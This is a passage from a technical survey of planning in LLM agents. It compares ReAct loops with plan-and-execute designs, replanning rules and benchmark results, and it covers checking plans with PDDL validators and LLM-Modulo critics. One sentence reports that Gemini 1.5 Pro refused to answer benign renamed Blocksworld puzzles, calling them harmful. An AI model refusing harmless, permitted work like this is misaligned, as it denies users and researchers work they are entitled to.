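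Kim and colleagues measured gains of this kind with GPT-3.5. On film recommendations, which needed eight independent searches, LLMCompiler took 5.47 seconds and ReAct took 20.47. On questions that needed only two searches, the times were 3.95 and 7.12 seconds. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct (26.73 seconds against 19.90 with GPT-4). They attribute this to planning time, though their system also opened every product in the search results, which ReAct didn't.

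A loop can get much of this speed without a separate planner if its model can request several tool calls in one turn. OpenAI's parallel function calling, then new, took 7.42 seconds on the film recommendations. A full task graph should help more when the work has several layers of dependent steps, because the loop still needs a model call between layers.

### How much detail to put in the plan

Prasad and colleagues kept their plans to a few steps because detailed plans depend on guesses. A ten-step plan for putting a clean mug on a desk, written before anyone knows where the mug is, can fail at step 2, making the remaining eight steps useless. However, their comparison system, which planned only once, needed more detailed plans because it had no way to split up a step later.

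A plan is too detailed if the system keeps rewriting steps it hasn't reached, or if steps refer to files that don't exist. A plan is too vague if the executor hits its limit on a single step, or produces a long list of actions under a heading like "update the application". Vague plans are also hard to review. For example, a developer could easily approve "Roll out the new column name" without noticing that it covers the staging migration as well as the edits.

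The level of detail can vary from step to step. For the rename, "update every reference" is detailed enough, since version control can undo a bad edit. The staging step should name the database, the script and the backup.

### A strong planner with a cheap executor

In many designs the planner runs less often than the executor, so using a more expensive model for planning seems sensible. Prasad and colleagues tried this on household tasks. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B completed 20.4% of the tasks as a ReAct loop and 43.3% when it executed plans from GPT-3.5. The combination did slightly better than GPT-3.5 alone in a ReAct loop (38.4%) but much worse than GPT-3.5 in both roles (58.3%), so the cheaper executor was still less reliable.

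Adding a planner can also make a good executor worse. On a benchmark of 165 web tasks, an executor that Erdogan and colleagues trained to work alone completed 36.97%. With an untrained planner, an executor trained on the same tasks completed only 23.63%. They think the untrained planner's advice didn't fit the websites and confused the executor. With their trained planner, the executor completed 43.63% when the plan was fixed and 53.94% when the planner rewrote it after every action.

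A builder can tell the two mistakes apart in the logs. A weak executor fails at steps that a competent person could follow, while a weak planner produces steps that the executor completes without finishing the task. If the logs are ambiguous, the builder can write a few plans by hand and give them to the executor. If the executor still fails, a more expensive planner won't help much.

### When to replan

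Most of these systems have a different rule for when the plan may change, and each rule goes wrong in its own way.

| What triggers a new plan | Example | Sign that it's the wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | HuggingGPT, ReWOO | Later steps run on empty or irrelevant results |
| The executor reports failure | ADaPT | Steps count as complete although their results are wrong |
| A graph finishes without an answer | LLMCompiler | Tasks keep running after an early result has made them pointless |
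| A step ends | Eino | Nearly every new plan is the old one minus its first step |
| An action ends | Plan-and-Act | As with Eino, but with more waiting |

Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest that the executor could decide when it needs a new plan. The system would then depend on the executor detecting its own mistakes. Prasad and colleagues found that their executor's reports of success closely matched the real outcomes, but they tested it in games that describe the effect of each action in words. In the rename, the executor could correctly report that it had changed all 41 matches even though the reporting script was still broken because the search had missed it.

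Failing tests are a better trigger there because they don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. A builder can write ordinary code that calls the planner again only when a test fails, a command returns an error or a file named in the plan is missing. The new plan must also account for what has already happened. If the local migration has run, an agent that starts again from step 1 will try to rename a column that no longer exists.

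### What gets lost between planner and executor

Suppose the developer adds to her request that a colleague is giving a demo on staging until five o'clock. The planner therefore puts the staging migration last. If the executor then receives only "Migrate staging and check that the application starts", it will run the migration at half past three, during the demo. A lost detail usually shows up when the executor breaks a condition in the original request or repeats searches the planner has already made. Sending the full request with each step fixes the first problem but uses more tokens.

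Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest how much missing information can matter. They gave ReAcTree and plain ReAct a shared memory that recorded where the agent had seen movable objects. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, the memory raised ReAct's success rate from 26% to 31% and ReAcTree's from 48% to 61%. With LLaMA 3.1 70B, ReAct gained 3 percentage points and ReAcTree 26. ReAct had less to gain because its earlier observations were already in its context. Without the memory, ReAcTree's separate agents would have had to search the same rooms again.

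Information can also be lost when results are passed back. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures each from ReAct and ReWOO. Bad reasoning caused 51 of ReWOO's failures and 76 of ReAct's. But in 11 cases ReWOO's solver drew the wrong conclusion from a sound plan and sound results, compared with 3 for ReAct. Some of ReWOO's plans also relied on unchecked assumptions. For example, one included a step to extract a person's age from a Wikipedia search result that might not contain it.

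*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a check for disagreements between the planner and the executor. Each model describes the same image of the environment, and the program compares the descriptions field by field. If they conflict, both models receive the two descriptions, with a note that neither is assumed to be right, and can revise the step or the action before it runs. For the rename, a similar check could ask both models which database the project's settings point to. It would catch the error if the plan was written for the local copy but the executor was connected to staging. It would miss the error if both models misread the settings in the same way.

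## Does planning first raise task success?

The original ReAct experiments couldn't answer this question because they didn't test a system that passes a plan to an executor. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with a model that reasoned without acting and an agent that acted without writing down its thoughts. In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared ReAct with ReWOO, which does pass a plan to an executor. With working tools, ReWOO beat ReAct on HotpotQA by less than two percentage points. The two systems differ in so many other ways that even a large gap would have been hard to attribute to the plan. Three studies from 2026 isolate the plan's effect better.

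### Plans in the prompt and plans in code

Oota and colleagues tested three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each model attempted the same tasks in three arrangements. In the plain ReAct loop it received only the task. In the "declared but unenforced" arrangement it first wrote a plan, which went into the prompt of the same loop. In the enforced arrangement the model read the task and named one of four kinds of plan, and ordinary code started an executor built for that kind:

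- The fixed-plan executor takes the steps in order and never replans.
- The sequential executor takes one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and gives them to workers.
- The search executor writes up to four competing plans and tries each from a fresh copy of the environment. A model then picks the best run, without seeing the benchmark's answers.

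Oota and colleagues also ran all four executors on every task, whatever the model would have chosen, so each executor has its own score.

The tasks came from the benchmarks ALFWorld, Mind2Web, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. Mind2Web tests website use on recordings of real sites, and WebArena tests it on working copies. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

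| Benchmark | Model | ReAct loop | Plan in a ReAct loop | Executor the model chose | Fixed-plan executor | Best single executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 79.6 (search) |
| | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 (search) |
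| | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 (search) |
| | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 (fixed plan) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 58.0 (search) |
| | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 | 57.7 (search) |
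| | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 43.2 | 29.0 | 37.8 (hierarchical) |

The paper's headline results are both for DeepSeek. Its ALFWorld success rate nearly doubles, from 48% to 92%, while its SWE-bench rate goes up by eight points, from 36% to 44%. The lower figure in each pair is for a plan in a ReAct loop, and the higher is for the best of the four executors. But a builder would have to try all four to know which was best. When the model chose the executor, DeepSeek solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks and 42% of the SWE-bench problems.

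The models were poor at choosing which executor to use for each task. For ten pairs of model and benchmark, Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, and the shuffled choices would have done about as well as the real ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek's ALFWorld score by up to 16 points but helped much less on the other benchmarks. Better choices may add little anyway. DeepSeek solved 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks with at least one of its four executors, but it solved 97.8% at least once in three attempts with the search executor alone.

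Simply putting a plan in the prompt changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average, raising it in six of the twelve pairs and lowering it in the other six. On Mind2Web, which also scores each click or entry separately, a plan lowered the share of correct steps by about three percentage points for all three models.

Bad plans don't seem to explain the failures. A second model rated DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans in this arrangement at 2.84 out of 3, as high as with any other executor, yet the agent failed more than half the tasks. Across the ALFWorld runs, a plan's rating barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). However, a language model's rating is weaker evidence than a check by an external verifier, which is available in some formal domains.

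### How often agents followed their plans

For their order check, Oota and colleagues used a program that matches each step of an unenforced plan to the agent's actions and ignores extra actions. For example, one ALFWorld plan was to carry two pillows to a sofa, one at a time. The agent tried to pick up both at once, then apparently had to go back for the second. That detour wouldn't count against the agent.

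DeepSeek kept to its plan in 68% of runs on WebArena and 27% on ALFWorld. The lowest figure was Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench, which falls outside the range of 22–45% given in the paper's abstract. Longer plans did worse, as Qwen's results show:

| Steps in the plan | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |
| Mind2Web | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
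| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. Suppose the agent carries out each step in its proper place with probability $q$, independently of the others. Qwen's 22.3% for SWE-bench plans of four or five steps then implies

$$q \approx 0.223^{1/4.5} \approx 0.72.$$

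With that $q$, about 11% of plans with six or seven steps should pass, and about 5% of those with eight to ten; the measured figures are 13.6% and 5.9%. So on SWE-bench, Qwen seems to have followed each step of a long plan about as closely as each step of a short one. The drop is steeper on ALFWorld, where the same calculation predicts 23% for six or seven steps but the measured figure is 9.5%. One possible reason is that each run was limited to 24 actions, and a long plan is more likely to reach that limit.

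These measurements are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71 of them, and the program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other.

Following the plan more closely didn't raise success either. The agents followed their plans best on WebArena, where adding the plan changed every model's success rate by less than two points.

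### Enforcement or extra attempts?

The fixed-plan executor is the cleanest test of enforcement because it adds little beyond making the agent take the steps in order. Compared with reading a plan in a ReAct loop, using the executor gained Gemma 36 points on ALFWorld, 12 on SWE-bench and 10 on Mind2Web. Qwen gained 8 points on SWE-bench and less than 3 elsewhere. DeepSeek gained 8 on ALFWorld and about 1 each on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but lost 10 on WebArena. So strict enforcement can help a weak model a lot, but it accounts for only a small part of DeepSeek's rise from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld.

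That rise came from the search executor, which tried 3.35 plans per task on average across all the benchmarks. An agent with three or four attempts should do better than one with a single attempt, even without a plan. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct loop three times on each task and had the same judge pick a run. They also counted the tasks that at least one of the three runs solved, which is the score a perfect judge would get.

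| Benchmark | Model | One ReAct run | Three runs, judge picks | Three runs, perfect pick | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| | Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| | Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

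On ALFWorld, extra attempts alone can't explain DeepSeek's result. Even a perfect judge choosing among three ReAct runs would reach only 60.0% success, so the runs that followed plans must have been better or more varied. Variety is a plausible explanation. In one example where the agent had to find a tomato, one plan started at the fridge and the other at the countertop, whereas three ReAct runs might all start at the fridge. For Qwen, the extra attempts account for about half of search's lead over a single ReAct run.

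On SWE-bench, search did slightly worse than three ReAct runs with the same judge, so its small gains could easily come from extra attempts. The hierarchical executor did better, and it doesn't repeat the whole task. But it generally used more tokens and model calls than ReAct, and the study doesn't compare the two with equal computation.

The hierarchical executor's SWE-bench score is also hard to attribute to following a plan. In the one set of runs that Oota and colleagues checked for this, DeepSeek's plans had 13.7 parts on average, and the executor completed about two of them. It finished the whole plan on only 0.5% of tasks but solved about 44% of them. Perhaps the worker on an early part often fixed the bug, which made the remaining parts unnecessary.

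Search also needs an environment that the agent can reset between attempts, such as a simulated kitchen. In the column rename, an agent could try three plans on throwaway databases, but it couldn't try all three on staging without migrating the shared database three times. The 91.8% result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the agent gets only one try.

### Turning a maintained plan on and off

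Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a coding harness that let them switch planning off without changing anything else. With planning on, the system prompt includes an instruction to write a plan for any task that isn't trivial, and a reminder on the first turn repeats it. The model writes and revises the plan with an `update_plan` tool, and the harness adds the current version to every later prompt. Switching planning off removes the instructions, the reminders and the tool.

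Both versions are ReAct loops with no separate planner. Nobody approves the plan and no code forces the agent to follow it, so the experiment tests only whether keeping a plan in context helps the model.

The experiments covered three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one model from the French company Mistral, on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each table cell gives the result without planning, then with it.

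| Model | SWE-bench success | SWE-bench cost per task | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

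Only the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench is statistically significant. For the three stronger models, the success rate was slightly lower with planning in five of the six comparisons and unchanged in the sixth. Each model attempted each task only once in each setting, so these small differences could be due to chance.

Planning helped the 30B model by keeping its runs from ending so early. Without planning, its median SWE-bench run lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of runs ended before it had edited any file. With planning, the median was 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. A reminder to edit something before stopping might help as much, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one. Planning also raised the cost per solved SWE-bench problem, calculated as cost divided by success rate, from about 15 cents to 36 cents.

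The 120B model's results don't fall neatly between those of the weak and strong models. On SWE-bench, 24.4% of its runs ended without an edit when it planned first, compared with 15.6% when it didn't, and the average run cost more with planning. On Terminal-Bench, planning shortened its longest runs, which cut its cost by about a quarter.

Planning cut the cost of SWE-bench by about 30% for the two strongest models. The 550B model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74, and Mistral's from 68 to 53. Most of the eliminated turns were checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues consider those checks redundant, and the nearly unchanged success rates support that. A developer should still look at which checks the agent skips, since a test after the edits exposed the broken reporting script in the column rename.

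Fan and colleagues' result for strong models agrees with what Oota and colleagues found when they put a plan in the prompt. The results for weak models are harder to reconcile. Nemotron 30B nearly doubled its SWE-bench score when it was shown a plan, while Gemma's score on that benchmark didn't improve when it read its plan, only when code gave it the steps. This may be because Nemotron's harness repeated the plan on every turn and asked the model to keep it up to date.

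The run lengths also raise a doubt about Oota and colleagues' SWE-bench scores. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps, and their stronger models typically used far more than 24 turns. If ReAct agents in Oota and colleagues' study often ran out of actions, the enforced executors' advantage could come partly from how they used a limited number of actions. The plain loop scored 38.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, far below the 96.40% that a sibling model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached in mini-SWE-agent, although the models also differ.

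### Fixed and rewritten plans on hard web tasks

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, asked whether a plan could help agents with web tasks they couldn't do without one. They ran five models without a planner on 381 WebArena tasks, with five attempts per model on each task. The 158 tasks on which all 25 attempts failed became the hard set.

The study compared two arrangements on these tasks. In the static one, a planner sees the goal and a screenshot of the first page and writes a plan once. An executor then follows that plan for up to 30 actions. In the dynamic one, a single agent writes a new plan and picks the next action at every step. Both used GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen 2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five runs per task.

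When both kinds of plan were numbered lists and one model did all the work, static plans had no higher success rate than dynamic plans, which the model kept rewriting. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 2.1% of runs with either kind. Qwen succeeded in 2.1% of runs with a static plan and 2.8% with a dynamic one, and Gemini in 3.0% and 3.7%, respectively. These differences are within the margin of error. However, Gemini solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once with dynamic plans, compared with 5.7% with static plans.

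Zambrano and colleagues conclude that static plans are more consistent. Among the tasks that Qwen solved at least once, it succeeded in 85% of runs with a static plan and 55% with a dynamic one, but the 85% is an average over only four tasks. The failures they describe are stronger evidence for static plans. One agent with a dynamic plan had to cut a product's price by 10%. It entered the right price but didn't save it, then cut the price again and kept cutting until it ran out of steps. An agent that rewrites its plan every turn can lose track of what it has already done. Keeping a record of completed steps might prevent this without fixing the whole plan in advance.

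The static plan was also written as a paragraph, a checklist or pseudocode. With a paragraph, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose to 3.8% and Gemini's to 5.6%. Qwen did best with a checklist, also at 3.8%. These results beat the dynamic lists, but some of the advantage is probably luck, since each is the best result from four formats. The highest share of tasks solved at least once, 10.7%, came from a numbered list that GPT-4.1-mini wrote and Gemini carried out.

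The study's boldest claim, that planning makes impossible tasks possible, doesn't follow from its evidence. The planning agents together solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once, but they had 195 attempts at each task, counting every combination of models and formats, while the agents without plans had 25. Zambrano and colleagues report no further attempts at the hard tasks by agents without plans. They acknowledge that more runs might have reduced the number of hard tasks, which had already fallen from 188 after one run per model to 158 after five.

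If a task has a 2% chance of success per attempt without a plan, it has a $0.98^{25} \approx 60\%$ chance of failing all 25 attempts and landing in the hard set. The chance of solving it at least once in five new attempts without a plan is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%$, which is about as good as the best planning result in the study. Planning may well have helped on some of these tasks, but new runs without a plan are needed to tell.

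### Which tasks and which models benefit

The best evidence for planning comes from ALFWorld, where the agent must search unfamiliar rooms for objects and can start again if it fails. Oota and colleagues also found that enforced executors gained most on longer tasks, while ReAct loops, with or without a plan, got much worse as tasks got longer. The methods differed little on short tasks.

For web tasks, a builder should be careful about fixing a plan before the agent has seen the pages. On WebArena, DeepSeek did worse with the fixed-plan executor than with no plan. Erdogan and colleagues' trained planner did better when it could rewrite its plan after every action. Search did well on WebArena, but it wouldn't suit a site where each attempt places an order.

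In code repair, keeping a written plan will probably make a strong model cheaper to run but is unlikely to help it solve many more problems. A plan might help a weak model solve a lot more, but a stronger model without one could be the better purchase. On SWE-bench, Nemotron 120B without planning solved 46.6% of problems at 25 cents per problem attempted, while the 30B model with planning solved 25.2% at 9 cents. The larger model therefore cost more per solved problem, about 54 cents compared with 36.

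None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and SWE-bench Verified is now too easy for either model to show much gain from planning. The trend in Fan and colleagues' results suggests that planning would save money with such models rather than help them solve more tasks, but that is a guess from four weaker models. Anyone with an agent in production can check by running the same tasks several times with the plan tool on and several times with it off, then comparing success and cost.

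## Checking a plan by machine before it runs

Planning before acting adds little to the success rate of strong models, so much of the reason to separate planning from execution is that the plan can be checked before it runs. An external verifier, a program outside the model that tests whether a plan is valid, can do part of this check.

### What makes a plan valid

Researchers in automated planning have an exact definition of validity. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, describe a planning problem by its domain (the actions that exist and their rules), an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. The agent can execute $a$ in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is then

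$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and every goal fact holds at the end.

The field's standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm moves one block at a time. In PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the usual notation, picking up a block from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
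  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and the arm isn't holding it. Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that takes the two goals in that order might write the following plan, which a validator checks line by line:

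| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Yes | The arm holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Yes | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up A | Yes | The arm holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Yes | A is on B, so B is no longer clear |
| 5 | Pick up B | No: B is not clear | None |

The validator stops at step 5 and reports the missing fact, `(clear B)`. A valid plan builds the tower from the bottom. After step 2, the arm picks up B, stacks it on C, picks up A and stacks it on B.

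Checking a plan takes one pass through it, whereas finding one may mean searching a huge number of action sequences. But the validator checks the plan only against the domain description. If block A is too heavy for the arm and the description omits this, the validator will accept a plan that fails on the real robot.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

PlanBench has eight kinds of test, including replanning and predicting what a plan will do. Researchers have mostly used its plan-generation test, which has 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks. PlanBench also includes versions of these problems with everything renamed, to test whether a model works out a plan or recalls similar text. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings as names. The problems are otherwise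 the same, and a classical planner (a program that searches systematically for a valid plan) solves them as easily as before.

The table shows how many of the 600 problems some early models solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | Not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The GPT-4 results appeared in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which concluded that any planning success probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalized this conclusion in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They think other researchers had mistaken knowledge about plans for the ability to plan. A model's wedding plan, for example, can seem convincing because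 nobody checks whether its steps interfere with one another.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that o1 nearly solved the ordinary set. On 110 larger problems, with six to twenty blocks, it solved only 23.6%. They also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible goal. o1 correctly identified 27 of these as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1 cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the table above, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

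### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they have since updated with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, the classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and the validator VAL checked every plan the models wrote. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360. Renaming doesn't affect the classical planners.

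| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The blanket claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. Corrêa and colleagues say the question is "settling". But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, performs unevenly. It solved all 45 tasks in the Spanner domain but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The classical planners also typically needed only seconds on a single processor core. When a classical planner fails, it normally returns no plan, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks fine, so even the best model still needs the validator.

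Memorisation could explain some of the scores, but recognising the domains doesn't seem to be how the model kept its score up after they were renamed. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains despite the random names, but never the remaining four. After renaming, the number of tasks it solved fell by a net 7 from 141 in the domains it didn't recognise, and by a net 7 from 104 in those it did.

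*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on PlanBench itself. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld without help, but GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3%. Each model then translated the problems into PDDL, repaired the translations using a validator's error messages, and passed them to a classical planner. GPT-5.4's score rose to 100%, while Gemini's hardly changed.

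### Do these tests understate the models?

One objection is that a renamed problem tests reading as well as planning. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measured the effect by gradually replacing the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The success rate of Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The optimal plans stayed the same, so the wording alone must account for the drop, though its exact size is uncertain with only 40 problems.

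Other failures had even less to do with planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems, calling them harmful, and Valmeekam and colleagues left it out of those results. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained on ordinary planning problems scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld because it tended to answer with the original action names. That score doesn't show whether its plans would have worked with the original names.

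The reading objection explains only part of GPT-4's difficulty. Even when the critics gave it the translation from the Mystery words back to the ordinary ones, it solved only 10% of the problems, far below its score on the ordinary set.

Whether the renamed scores matter to a builder depends on the names the agent will encounter. Names in a repository are mostly meaningful, so the ordinary scores are probably the better guide. But a settings file called `local` might point to the staging database, and an agent that relies on the name would plan for the wrong database.

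Scoring can also reject valid plans. In an example from PlanBench, GPT-4's plan had six steps and the reference plan had four, but the validator correctly accepted the longer plan. La Malfa and colleagues instead used GPT-5 mini to compare each plan with a reference answer, and they warn that this method is brittle. That may explain part of GPT-5.4's low score, although Gemini got nearly full marks under the same method.

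### LLM-Modulo: propose, criticise, repeat

Kambhampati and colleagues didn't conclude that language models are useless for planning. They proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and external verifiers decide whether to accept them:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translator, which can also be a language model, converts the plan into a format that programs can check.
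3. A set of critics examines it. One might check preconditions, another the budget, and a third the user's stated preferences.
4. If every critic accepts the plan, the loop ends. Otherwise a controller collects the complaints and adds them to the prompt.
5. The model proposes a new plan, and the loop continues until the critics accept one or it reaches a limit.

The guarantee comes entirely from the critics. If they are sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they check, any plan they all accept obeys those rules, however poor the model is. Whether the system finds such a plan depends on the model.

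In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests. In one request, a person travelling alone from Washington wants three days in Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The model received the relevant flights, hotels and restaurants and had to produce an itinerary that met every constraint. With up to ten rounds per request, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0% to 5.0%.

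The critics worked better together than separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 2.8% with only the common-sense checks, such as whether the itinerary is complete. It reached 1.6% with only the hard constraints, such as the budget, and 1.1% with only the format checks.

Gundawar and colleagues built their critics from the benchmark's own scoring rules, so the model received feedback on exactly what the score measured. Checks that cover only part of what matters should produce a smaller gain. GPT-4 Turbo produced an itinerary for every request, but almost 80% of the itineraries still broke a rule after the loop ended. If a harness runs the last candidate when the rounds run out, there is no guarantee that the plan it runs has passed the checks.

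The loop did better on classical problems. Valmeekam and colleagues report that in earlier tests it reached 82% on a subset of Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a package-delivery domain. The feedback may not be necessary. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model could do well by making many guesses and letting a sound verifier pick a correct one.

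Writing critics takes work, but a model can help. GPT-4 Turbo wrote code for most of the TravelPlanner critics, and Gundawar and colleagues typically had to make only small corrections. Someone still has to test that code, because a critic with a bug can approve bad plans.

### Models as critics of their own plans

Asking a model whether its own plan is valid is simpler, but its approval can be almost useless as evidence. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) compared a model's verdicts on 100 Blocksworld plans with VAL's. The model accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. As a result, 41% of the plans it approved were invalid, compared with 45% of all the plans.

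Self-criticism can even lower a model's success rate. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. When it reviewed its own answers, it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and then submitted a wrong one.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues instead that self-critique does improve planning, based on tests on Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld. Newer models may well be better critics, and the failures above come from models that were also poor planners. But even a better critic can't guarantee that a plan is correct.

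### Acting step by step against planning ahead

An agent loop may also be able to correct itself by observing the environment as it acts. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) tests whether these observations make up for not planning ahead. It uses 50 tasks written in plain English, each with a hidden PDDL version that determines whether an action is possible. Ten of the tasks have no solution.

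Offline, the model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Online, it acted through tools and could query the current state at any time, but a successful action returned only an acknowledgement, and an impossible action ended the run.

Under these rules, working online should never be harder than planning offline, because an agent can fetch the task description with four calls, write the whole plan as it would offline, and then execute it. The budget left room for this, since it was three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20 calls. If the agent does worse online than the same model does offline, the cause is how the agent works.

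All four models did worse. The table gives success rates on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Offline, direct prompt | Offline, best of six prompts | ReAct | ReAct with reflection | ReAct with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
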